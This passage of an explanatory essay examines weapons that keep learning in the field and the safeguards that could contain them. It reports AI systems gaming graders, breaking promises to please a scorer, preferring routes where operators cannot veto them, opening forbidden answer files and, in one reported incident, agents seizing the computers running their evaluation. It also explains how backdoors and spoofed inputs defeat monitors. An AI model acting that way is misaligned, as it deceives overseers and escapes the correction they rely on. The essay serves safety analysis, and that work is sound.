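Armies would field learning weapons in large numbers, and if the machines don't share what they learn, each becomes a different weapon. Press and colleagues' experiments suggest how far apart they could drift. They ran one method nine times on the easiest version of their main test, always from the same starting weights but with the distortions arriving in different orders and at different speeds. Its accuracy averaged 22.2%, with a spread of 18.4 points either way. The frozen model averaged 34.1% and varied by about 0.2 points. Drones that left the factory with identical software could diverge in a similar way after a month in different valleys, and testing one would then reveal little about how another performs.

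Separate learning does not always lead to wide divergence, since the method with regular resets varied by less than a point on the same test. Separate learning can also help with supervision. If one drone classifies a vehicle as a tank and its neighbours, with the same view, classify it as a tractor, the disagreement is a reason to hold fire.

Fleet learning keeps the machines alike, but then their errors coincide. Imagine 1,000 drones, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on a given mission. The average is one failure per mission, whether the faults are separate or shared. The risk is still very different:

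| For 1,000 drones on one mission | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that more than five fail | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 0.1% |

When drones have separate faults, a commander can expect a failure on most missions and plan for one or two. If they all share a fault, 999 missions out of 1,000 go perfectly and every drone fails on the other one, so a long record of clean missions would be less reassuring than it looks.

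Real fleets would fall somewhere between the two columns. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, $n$ the number of drones and $p$ the chance that one fails, the variance of the number of failures is:

$$np(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

In a large fleet, even a weak correlation between failures ($\rho = 0.01$) makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

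Drones running the same frozen model share faults too, so the tyres would fool all of them at once. But people can look for those faults before any drone flies. In a fleet that learns, a fault can appear after the drones have passed their tests and spread before anyone notices it. Sharing what the drones learn also gives an enemy who has fooled one drone a way to affect the others. If Souly and colleagues' result carries over, the fleet's larger pool of clean data might not offset the poisoned data.

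The obvious safeguard is staged release, in which ten drones receive the new lesson first and the other 990 get it only if those ten behave well. A bad lesson caught at this stage affects ten drones instead of 1,000. Rare faults are harder to catch this way. If each of the ten drones flies ten times, a fault that occurs in 5% of flights has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs in 0.1% of flights has less than a 10% chance. A backdoor might not appear at all during the trial, because an enemy who had planted one could wait until the whole fleet carried it before using the trigger.

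The ten drones must also encounter the right conditions, and somebody has to notice what they hit. If the drones record every strike as correct, the lesson about civilian trucks will appear to have succeeded. A careful army would have people check those strikes and decide whether to release the lesson to the other 990 drones. For those drones, the lesson would be a gated update that they had to wait for.

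## Could a learning weapon change what it is trying to do?

In each of these failures, the drone's goal was still tanks, but it pursued that goal badly. A more serious worry is that learning could change the goal itself. The legal scholars who distinguish optimising from modifying think this is unlikely. In their account, a learning weapon improves its methods while its goals stay fixed, so people still know its purpose even when its behaviour surprises them.

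Engineers write down a goal for the weapon, but its weights determine what it does, and training favours whatever weights score well. If two different goals would earn the same score in training, the score can't show which one the weapon has learned.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the textbook case, researchers rewarded an AI video game player for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player still ran to the right-hand end. Nobody could have spotted the problem from the training scores, because every run to the right had ended at a coin. AI researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the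 coin example to introduce models that produce the right output for the wrong reason.

The same thing can happen in software that only classifies pictures. Højmark and colleagues also cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from rather than signs of the disease.

Suppose engineers train the tank-hunting drone in a simulator where every enemy column drives west and civilians never do. The drone would score equally well by attacking tanks or by attacking whatever drives west. The engineers would see which it had learned only when civilians started fleeing west.

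A frozen drone could have this fault too, and learning might correct it. Højmark and colleagues note that more training usually reduces such errors. If the game had kept rewarding the player for collecting coins after the coins were moved, the player would probably have learned to look for them. But the drone can only learn from its mistakes in this way if its score drops when it hits the wrong vehicle, and a drone that counts every burning vehicle as a success never gets that lower score. Learning in the field can also introduce the fault after testing. A drone that looked for tanks when it left the factory could spend a week in a valley where all the tanks happen to drive west, and learn to look for westbound vehicles instead.

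*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and arranges goals in a hierarchy in which lower goals serve higher ones. It also argues that people can lose this kind of control through AI far below superintelligence. By this definition, the commander has lost some control once "stop the enemy column" has become "hit what drives west", even though the order still stands and the drone has not disobeyed it. The legal scholars' argument covers only the top of the hierarchy.

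### A habit that pays

Trial-and-error training also strengthens habits that nobody meant to reward, provided that they tend to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to the training of language models. In its standard form the equation is:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

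Here $z$ measures how strongly one training attempt shows a trait, and $w$ is the weight training gives that attempt based on its reward. The bars mark averages. The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if attempts that show it tend to score higher. The second term is transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

An invented example shows how fast selection can work. A drone can reach its targets over a ridge, where the operator's radio works, or through a gorge, where it doesn't. A hit scores 1, and a miss or a veto by the operator scores 0. Over the ridge, 60% of missions end in a hit, 20% in a miss and 20% in a veto. No veto gets through in the gorge, so 80% of missions there end in a hit. The drone starts by using each route half the time, and each round of learning scales a route's share of missions in proportion to its average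 score. At the start, the average score across both routes is 0.7 and the covariance between using the gorge and the score is 0.05, so the first round raises the gorge's share by $0.05/0.7$, from 50% to 57%. After ten rounds it is 95%.

The drone has come to prefer the route where nobody can stop it, even though it has no representation of the operator. In principle, this is easy to fix. If the score counts an obeyed veto as a success, both routes earn 0.8 and the preference never forms. But someone has to think of that beforehand, and real habits are rarely so easy to identify.

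*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked three features of a language model's internal activity during 20 steps of training on school maths problems, with the transmission term held at zero. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it then moved, although the size and course of the change differed between features. This supports using the equation to keep track of changes, but it does not let anyone predict which habits a weapon would pick up over a month in the field, especially since a habit's correlation with reward can change during training.

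The gorge example resembles a more dramatic and famous story, which the US Air Force colonel who told it later described as a thought experiment. At a London conference in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton spoke of a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator had vetoed some of the strikes. After its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. Many news outlets reported this as a test, but Hamilton afterwards said that he had misspoken and that no such simulation had taken place.

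It is therefore not evidence of how any real drone has behaved. As a thought experiment, it correctly shows that a learner has a reason to avoid vetoes if its score doesn't account for them. It is less plausible that the drone would kill its operator. To do so deliberately, it would have to represent the operator as the cause of its lost points and plan accordingly. Trial and error alone would find the gorge much sooner, because the drone chooses a route on every mission but would have to attack its operator by accident before it could learn that doing so raised its score.

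### Small lessons with wide effects

Language models can change more broadly than this, and after less training. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues in 2025 trained a well-behaved model to write computer code full of security holes. The model then behaved badly on unrelated tasks too. It suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, gave tips for making money that involved theft and violence, and picked Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Harmless training can also have broad effects. After training on the 19th-century names of birds, a model also expressed 19th-century views about women.

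One possible explanation is that the model has already learned rough representations of many kinds of character from human writing, and that narrow training moves it towards one of them. If so, a language-model agent that plans strikes could learn the wrong lesson from the ten civilian trucks. An image classifier trained on those strikes would learn an inaccurate representation of military trucks. But an agent that can read the rest of the file, including a report that the trucks were civilian, would learn that unlawful attacks count as successes, which is uncomfortably similar to learning to write insecure code. This extrapolates from experiments on code and birds.

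The bad behaviour does not always spread to unrelated tasks. Astral Codex Ten also describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them easier to cheat at than to solve. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model when the task had nothing to do with hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, Anthropic could get it to do such things by adding a message that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

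This is fairly reassuring for a chatbot, since most conversations have no visible grader, but less so for a weapon that learns from its results. Somebody or something has to score every mission for the weapon to learn from it, so it would always operate in conditions like those in which Hacker Opus misbehaved.

Good conduct learned in one area can also spread to others. OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's ordinary training and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered deception and cheating among other things. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health. Most important for in-field learning, harmful later training weakened these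 traits less than it did in the ordinary model. An army could train a weapon's planning software this way before deploying it, and the traits might survive a good deal of bad data.

Good habits learned in OpenAI's scenarios might also not carry over to a strike planner. The scenarios came from fields such as medicine, education and law, where helping someone and not harming anyone usually call for the same action. A strike planner has to do harm in some cases and refuse in others that look very similar. Finding out whether the habits hold up there would take a separate experiment, which could be run in simulation with fairly few resources.

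Models can also pass traits to other models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the first model in each of three lines learned a trait from text about owls, and later models were trained only on numbers. The trait showed in 56% of answers in the first generation trained on numbers and in 21% by the tenth. The original model showed it in none of 300 answers. The trait faded more slowly in internal measurements, which at the tenth generation were still 47% to 58% of the teacher's level, depending on the network layer measured.

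If each new model in a fleet trains on the output of the last, a reviewer could read all of that output and find nothing wrong with it. The decline is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that a trait tends to fade when nothing rewards it. But selection would favour a trait that also raises the score, like the preference for the gorge.

### Pleasing the grader

A model that understands enough about its own training could change its goal to satisfying whatever scores it, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and an honest model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Asking the model about its goal isn't reliable either, since a capable model may recognise the question as a test.

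So the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, changed what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Finally, the researchers gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

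| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader whichever way the grader leaned. Anyone who tested it under that belief alone would see the 9% and think it was very honest. In a separate set of 14 coding evaluations on trivial matters, such as a preference for double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been through training in cheating shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

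These are good experiments, partly because Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had built to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party. They claim the result only for the kinds of task they tested. o3 is now an old model, and the versions they used were not those OpenAI released to the public.

In a weapon, the grader might be software that examines video after a strike, or an officer who marks recommendations as good or bad. A reward-seeking planner would favour strikes that look successful to the grader. It could learn to prefer targets that burn visibly, or to leave unfavourable details out of its summary. Better feedback would have corrected the drone that mistook civilian trucks for military ones. With a reward-seeking planner, better feedback would help only with problems the grader can detect, because the planner would still be aiming for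 the grader's approval.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a small mathematical model, suggests that variety in training tasks is part of the reason a system might learn to pursue what the grader wants. A system can do well on one task by learning tricks specific to that task. Across hundreds of different tasks, working out what the grader wants is a single skill that helps with all of them, so beyond some level of variety, training favors it. In the mathematical model, this holds if thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay acknowledges that several of its other assumptions are unrealistic, including that getting better at a task and getting better at pleasing the grader never help each other.

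If the idea is right, a drone that keeps learning one job in one valley is unlikely to become reward-seeking, but the risk is much higher for a general planning model that learns from every mission of a large fleet. This is awkward for supporters of fleet learning, because the variety that raises the risk also makes a model robust to new disguises.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to give such arguments a firmer basis. It presents a formal way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common and reports tests on several models and training methods. A weapons developer could in principle use such measurements to stop a training run before a bad trait took hold. But in the field, much of the training pressure comes from the enemy and the terrain,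 and no engineer is there to take the measurements.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that try to get high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, much as Hamilton's imaginary drone turned to attacking the tower. Christiano doesn't think any of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

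At least one recent fix looks promising. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth) describes a method from the company Goodfire that reads signals inside a model and rewards it for reaching an answer in the right way. In one test, models had access to a file of answers to maths puzzles but were told not to open it. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire reports that its method sharply reduces this kind of behaviour. So far it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones, which is a serious limitation for chatbots but may matter less for weapons that carry small models.

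Ordinary testing also has some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and leaves open how well test results carry over. But OpenAI found that models that did better on one of its tests also tended to do better in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might fear. These findings come from models whose training had finished. If a planner kept learning after it was tested, its test results could stop matching its behavior in real use.

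### Which weapons could this happen to?

Most of these experiments used large language models, which are very different from most of the AI inside armed drones. The small recognition networks in Ukrainian and Russian drones take in a picture and put out a label or an outline. They don't choose between courses of action, so they can't change their plans or try to please anyone. They can still learn to rely on the wrong clue, as the pneumonia detector did. Booth reports that Goodfire's method also discouraged medical-image models from relying on misleading clues in early tests, so this problem may be easier to treat than the ones found in language models.

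AI pilots fall somewhere in between, because they choose actions over time. A system can plan even if it has no language. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained small networks to forage for food in a simulated world, with no map and no instruction to plan. The networks learned to explore systematically, remember where the food was and plan ahead implicitly. The researchers could see this only with analysis tools inspired by neuroscience, not from the networks' scores. The networks kept looking for food, so this is evidence of hidden planning, not of a changed goal. Still, an AI combat pilot trained in a similar way could have plans that its test scores do not reveal.

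Armed forces also use language models, such as Claude inside Maven and Defense Llama, mostly at headquarters. DARPA's agents for missions with several aircraft need not be language models. With Maven, people still decided what to strike, so a change in such a model's aims would show up first in its advice, through which targets it ranked highest and how it described them. That could be hard to notice, because at the reported rate of 5,000 targets a day, a single team working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each.

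Language-model agents have already gone well beyond an assigned task. In the Hugging Face incident, named after the AI company involved, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and did not see humans as obstacles to overcome. The drone in Hamilton's story did see humans that way. The story is still fiction, but it is less far-fetched for a language-model agent than it was for a drone in 2023.

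The worst case requires a language-model agent that directs weapons itself and keeps learning during operations. No public account from Ukraine or Iran describes one. An army could come close unintentionally if it let a planning assistant keep notes on which of its recommendations officers had accepted. The assistant's weights and instructions would not change, but approval would become its measure of success, and over a few weeks the notes could shift its recommendations towards whatever tired officers are most likely to approve.

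## What can keep a learning weapon within limits?

Nobody can yet reliably determine a weapon's goal from its model weights, so most safeguards limit what the weapon can do, whatever it has learned. Aviation and weapons engineers have used some of these safeguards for decades. The simplest ones depend least on understanding what the weapon has learned.

### Limits set before launch

A commander can limit where and for how long a weapon operates, what types of target it attacks and how many times it attacks. The ICRC wants such limits, and also wants armies to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator before continuing.

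Limiting the number of attacks gives the firmest guarantee. If each of $N$ drones can attack at most $k$ times, the fleet can make at most $Nk$ wrongful attacks, however badly the learning goes, though each attack could kill several people. A drone that explodes on its target can attack only once, so it already has $k=1$. For a reusable drone carrying eight grenades, a limit of two would sometimes mean returning with six unused.

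Limits on area and time reduce what the weapon can encounter. If 20 civilian vehicles an hour cross the assigned area, a half-hour mission exposes 10 of them to the drone and a three-day mission exposes 1,440. A short mission also leaves less time for the weapon's behavior to drift. However, the weapon may miss a target that arrives late or stays just outside the area.

A limit on target type is weaker, because the weapon's recognition software determines what counts as that type. A "tanks only" limit offers little protection once the drone has learned to classify tractors as tanks. The ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That rules out houses and lorries that become lawful targets only because of how they are being used, but it still relies on the drone to recognise a tank correctly.

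### Locking the part that chooses targets

Engineers can freeze the recognition software and let only the steering, navigation or radio software learn. The drone then keeps identifying tanks with the software that people tested. However, it still can't recognise tanks covered with tyres until it receives an update that has passed the required checks, so the army gives up much of what it wanted from in-field learning.

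Locking the recognition network leaves a gap, because learning elsewhere in the system can change the images the network receives. Suppose the drone learns that flying ten metres above the ground helps it avoid radar. Its recognition software, which engineers tested on views from above, now receives side views of every vehicle. Ukraine's engineers had the reverse problem when they moved from roadside cameras to drone footage. Software that learns to correct glare could cause similar trouble. A proper lock would cover everything between the lens and the trigger, and would allow attacks only from heights and angles included in the tests.

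The compromise in which a weapon learns only when to hold fire amounts to a one-way lock. Let $A_0$ be the set of objects that the tested model would attack, and $L_t$ the set that a second, learning model would attack at time $t$. The drone attacks only what is in both:

$$A_t = A_0 \cap L_t$$

Nothing outside $A_0$ can become a target, whatever the learning model picks up, but civilian deaths could still rise. If a drone with one warhead wrongly spares a tank, it will fly on and may use the warhead on a tractor that both models mistake for a tank.

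### A monitor that can take over

Run-time assurance adds a simple, verified monitor that overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to cross a safety limit. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its main parts as a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers and for updating control software while a system was running, which is close to what a learning weapon does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller need not be as capable as the high-performance one. On a quadcopter, it might only brake and hover.

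Suppose a drone is flying at 30 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor and motors take half a second to react. The distance it needs is:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30(0.5) + \frac{30^2}{2(5)} = 15 + 90 = 105\ \text{m}$$

The monitor must therefore take over at least 105 metres before the boundary. To do that, it needs to know the drone's position, speed and braking power, but not what the drone has learned.

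| Speed | Braking | Monitor must take over at |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 5 m/s² | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | 105 m |
| 60 m/s | 5 m/s² | 390 m |
| 30 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 195 m |

The margin reduces the drone's working space. With a 105-metre margin, the drone can fly at 30 m/s in any direction over 62% of a square one kilometre across, but only 9% of a 300-metre square. It can still use the margin if it slows down or flies parallel to the edge.

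Stronger braking makes it much easier to keep a drone within a boundary. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) tested a drone that approached a virtual fence at 104 km/h (about 29 m/s). It began braking 15 metres from the fence and stopped 1.7 metres short, which implies an average deceleration of about 31 m/s². The safety software, which ran on a 10-gram onboard computer, also stopped the drone when the testers simulated a loss of radio contact.

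A fighter jet can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a turn. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that has also carried AI pilots. Their system blends the pilot's command $k_d$ with a fallback command $k_b$, a level turn away from the fence:

$$k = (1-\lambda)\,k_d + \lambda\,k_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

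Here $h$ is the remaining safety margin and $\beta$ sets how late and how sharply the system steps in. Far from the limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the fallback has full control.

In 14 tests in September 2024, a pilot repeatedly tried to push the aircraft past its limits. The aircraft never crossed the fence or left its altitude band, but it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers' model. Near the altitude floor, the system intervened earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot kept pushing.

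This is encouraging for learning machines, since a pilot who is trying to break the limits is a fair stand-in for a controller that has learned something bad. But a monitor that failed one time in ten would still have a 23% chance of passing 14 independent tests, so confidence in the monitor has to come mostly from the mathematical proof, which assumes an accurate enough model of the aircraft.

Damage can make that model wrong. If a broken motor halves the drone's braking power, a monitor that still takes over at 105 metres will let it cross the boundary at about 21 m/s and stop 90 metres outside. DARPA's adaptive controllers handle this kind of damage well, but if the monitor also learned, it would no longer be the one engineers had verified. It seems safer to set the margin for a badly damaged drone, even though this shrinks the working area.

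False measurements are worse. If an enemy's fake satellite signals make the drone appear 200 metres further inside its area than it is, the drone will stop about 200 metres outside, however good its brakes are. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, examines when a monitor can still apply its switching rule if someone has corrupted its inputs. A second way of finding the drone's position, such as matching the camera view to a terrain map, would help unless the same attack corrupted both.

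A drone can stay inside the fence and still drop a weapon outside it. A grenade dropped from 100 metres by a drone flying at 30 m/s lands about 135 metres further on, ignoring air resistance, so the monitor also has to block some releases. Most monitors protect only the vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends monitoring to restricted regions and a remaining budget. A weapon's monitor could similarly check a map, a clock and a count of attacks.

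A buyer would also want to know how often the monitor makes mistakes. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), on geofences for ground vehicles, counts both needless interventions and cases where the controller intervened but the vehicle still crossed the boundary. Needless interventions matter because soldiers may switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them.

### Is this person a civilian?

The monitor can check a fence because it can measure position without using the learned software. But no sensor measures whether a person is a civilian, so there is nothing reliable to put in for $h$. Under IHL, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or can no longer fight because of wounds. A camera might show a man with a rifle who could be a soldier, a shepherd guarding his flock, or a soldier about to surrender.

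The fallback is easy, since the weapon can hold fire, but the monitor lacks a trustworthy signal for when to trigger it. Holding fire every time would keep the weapon from harming civilians but also make it useless to the army.

Adding another recognition network helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies run-time assurance to perception, warns that duplicated learned components can share faults and favours a different algorithm or sensor for the check. Suppose a weapon's network mistakes 50 out of 1,000 civilians for fighters. A checker that independently catches 90% of such mistakes misses five. If both networks were trained on the same footage and both misread the same kind of coat, the checker may miss nearly all 50.

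Combining different types of sensor can help identify objects. Radar and a heat camera can confirm that a supposed tank is made of metal and has a hot engine, which rules out a pile of tyres but not a tractor. They help much less with people, because a soldier and a shepherd give off the same heat.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* discusses earlier work that treats a monitor as a sensor with known error rates and calculates the remaining risk. An army could try to measure how often a monitor misidentifies civilians by testing it on thousands of labelled examples. But the measured error rates would hold only while people dressed and behaved as they did in the examples, and enemy soldiers who learned how the monitor identified civilians would have good reason to change their dress and behaviour. This is a strong argument for keeping such weapons away from people altogether, as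 the ICRC proposes.

### Testing a lesson before it counts

Gated updates, which must pass tests before they take effect, can catch problems that the monitor misses. The tests should start with old cases, such as tanks in snow and tractors on farms, to find any that the new version no longer handles correctly. The Department of Defense directive requires tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded.

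A new version must correctly identify about 3,000 varied civilian vehicles without a mistake before testers can be 95% confident that it would wrongly attack fewer than one in 1,000. Even then, the result applies only to vehicles like those in the test.

The new version can then run on drones that the old version still controls, recording what it would have attacked. If the two disagree about 200 of the 10,000 vehicles they see, people can concentrate on those 200. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

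Trial running takes time, as well as computing power that small drones lack. In the earlier model of update delays, adding two days of trials to a one-day update would lower the average hit probability from 0.67 to 0.61 against an enemy who changes tactics every two weeks. The extra delay seems acceptable in that case, but not against an enemy who changes tactics every two days.

After the trials, a staged release gives the new version to a few drones before the rest. Each drone should keep the last approved version on board so that it can switch back if something goes wrong, which is called rollback. Rollback restores the old software quickly, but it also brings back that version's problem with tyres. It can't undo a strike or remove a lesson that other drones have already learned.

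Rolling a learning weapon back to an earlier version depends on good records. A Pentagon rule in force since September 2026 requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The rule covers software development but not weights that change in the field. If the Pentagon applied the same standard to those weights, no weapon could change its own target recognition during a mission.

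Identical monitors share faults, as identical models do. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where shared software faults are the main concern about common-cause failure and using different designs is the established defence. An army could give half its drones a monitor built by another team, but it would then have to verify two monitors.

Gates cause delays, and there is pressure to weaken them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about changes that might shorten testing.

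In September, Hegseth told the armed services not to repeat safety reviews of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That makes sense for a system that doesn't change after its review. If a weapon keeps learning, someone has to decide whether each resulting change is material, which is hard to know without testing the weapon again.

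### Expiry, shutdown and tampering

An operator in communication with a weapon should be able to switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it if this fails. Suppose self-destruction fails 10% of the time and the backup 1%. If the failures are independent, one weapon in 1,000 stays dangerous. But if both mechanisms rely on the same clock, a single fault could disable both, so a battery that runs flat is a better backup than more software.

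A timer could also trigger the kind of regular resets that worked for image-recognition models. Each reset would erase what the weapon had learned and return it to its approved version, even if it stayed in the field for weeks.

Civilian fallbacks can't easily be applied to weapons. In *DesCert* (2022), a drone that breaches its fence has five seconds to return to a safe position. If it fails, it lands, reports its location and ends the mission. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) describes a system that cuts the motors early enough for the falling craft to stay inside the fence. At 30 m/s and a height of 100 metres, the craft would travel about 135 metres forward as it fell, farther than if it braked.

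An armed drone that lands or falls leaves explosives for anyone to find, including children, and may leave its software for the enemy. A drone that self-destructs avoids both problems but explodes in a place nobody chose. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a better option for test aircraft, in which monitors hand control to a safety pilot, but a small drone has no pilot on board.

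The off switch also needs protection, because an enemy who could send the shutdown command could ground the whole fleet. Engineers can make each drone accept only commands with a valid cryptographic signature. But an owner whose keys are lost or out of date can't stop the drone either.

### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming is one of the main reasons to want weapons that learn in the field, but it also blocks the order to stop. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A commander whose link is jammed can't see what the weapon is doing or intervene, and is left with the decisions made before launch.

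Supporters can reply that the most dependable limits, such as a geographic boundary, a timer and a cap on the number of attacks, work without a communications link. The idea is old, as the ICRC notes that a 1907 treaty on naval mines required mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them.

Armies already set limits in advance for people. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, in which commanders give their intent and constraints and trust subordinates to act on their own. The paper proposes a version for military robots, but acknowledges that several of mission command's principles apply to machines only in some contexts. The difference between people and machines matters when the plan no longer fits the situation. A lieutenant who finds refugees in a supposedly empty valley can work out that the commander would not want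 the attack to go ahead, but a robot may check only that it is still inside its assigned area.

Built-in limits can be enough for short missions. A drone with one warhead, a 20-minute battery and a small assigned area can do only limited damage, even without a communications link. Learning would help a ground robot that is cut off for three weeks far more, but its timer would have to run for the full three weeks, leaving nearby civilians exposed to its mistakes throughout.

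An army could require the robot to receive fresh permission every six hours and hold fire without it. The enemy could then disarm the robot by jamming its communications link for six hours. The army could instead stop all learning whenever the link fails and let the robot keep fighting with the approved version of its software. But the robot would then be unable to learn in the conditions that were supposed to justify battlefield learning.

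A better compromise is to let a robot that has lost communications keep learning how to move and when to hold fire, while its area, number of attacks and set of possible targets stay fixed. It would still fail to recognize targets in new disguises until it received an update. These limits might also not be enough legally. The ICRC argues that built-in safety features do not by themselves satisfy a commander's duty to take precautions, and that the law may require using a different weapon that lets a person intervene, if one is available.

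### Capture and copying

The fence, timer and attack counter are part of a particular drone, not of the learned model's weights, so someone who copies the weights into another drone can leave these limits out.

The unencrypted Russian computer from the Zaporizhzhia attacks suggests that the capture of drones is a realistic problem. The US directive requires protection against tampering in hardware and software. Encryption helps while a drone is switched off, but the computer has to decrypt the model to run it, so a drone captured with its power on is harder to protect.

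A drone could also erase its model when it crashes. If it erased its mission log too, investigators might never learn why it had, for example, hit a bus. One solution is to keep the log but encrypt it with a public key, so that the drone can write to it but only the owner, who holds the matching private key, can read it.

Under the directive, foreign sales and transfers of autonomous weapons go through existing reviews of technology security and disclosure. For a learning weapon, such a review would need to cover what the weapon learns after the sale as well as the version originally sold. An ally's drones might, for example, learn something in another war and pass it back to the seller's fleet.

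Whether containment includes preventing the spread of copies is partly a matter of definition. The ICRC's paper treats proliferation as a separate risk from questions of international humanitarian law. That works for a legal analysis, but an engineer who limits only the original weapon's behaviour leaves any copies uncontrolled. Containment should therefore cover spread too, though engineers can promise less there, because an army can't recall a file from an enemy's computer the way it can recall a drone.

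A military can try to make a captured copy of its model less useful to the enemy. Drones can carry only the model they need for the mission and leave the training footage at base. Frequent updates also help, because a captured model reveals less about the fleet once the fleet is running a newer one. Weapons that learn in the field share this advantage because they keep changing, but with gated updates the owner still knows what the enemy has captured.

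## Can a weapon that keeps changing be lawfully approved, and who answers for it?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to conduct a legal review of whether a new weapon can be used lawfully when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. Lawyers can review the same version of a frozen model that will be used in war, but a model that learns in the field may have changed by the time it attacks.

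### What reviewers look for

McKee and Colclough explain in their Articles of War post that American reviewers first ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes, the reviewers consider restrictions on its use and may recommend extra training or rules of engagement.

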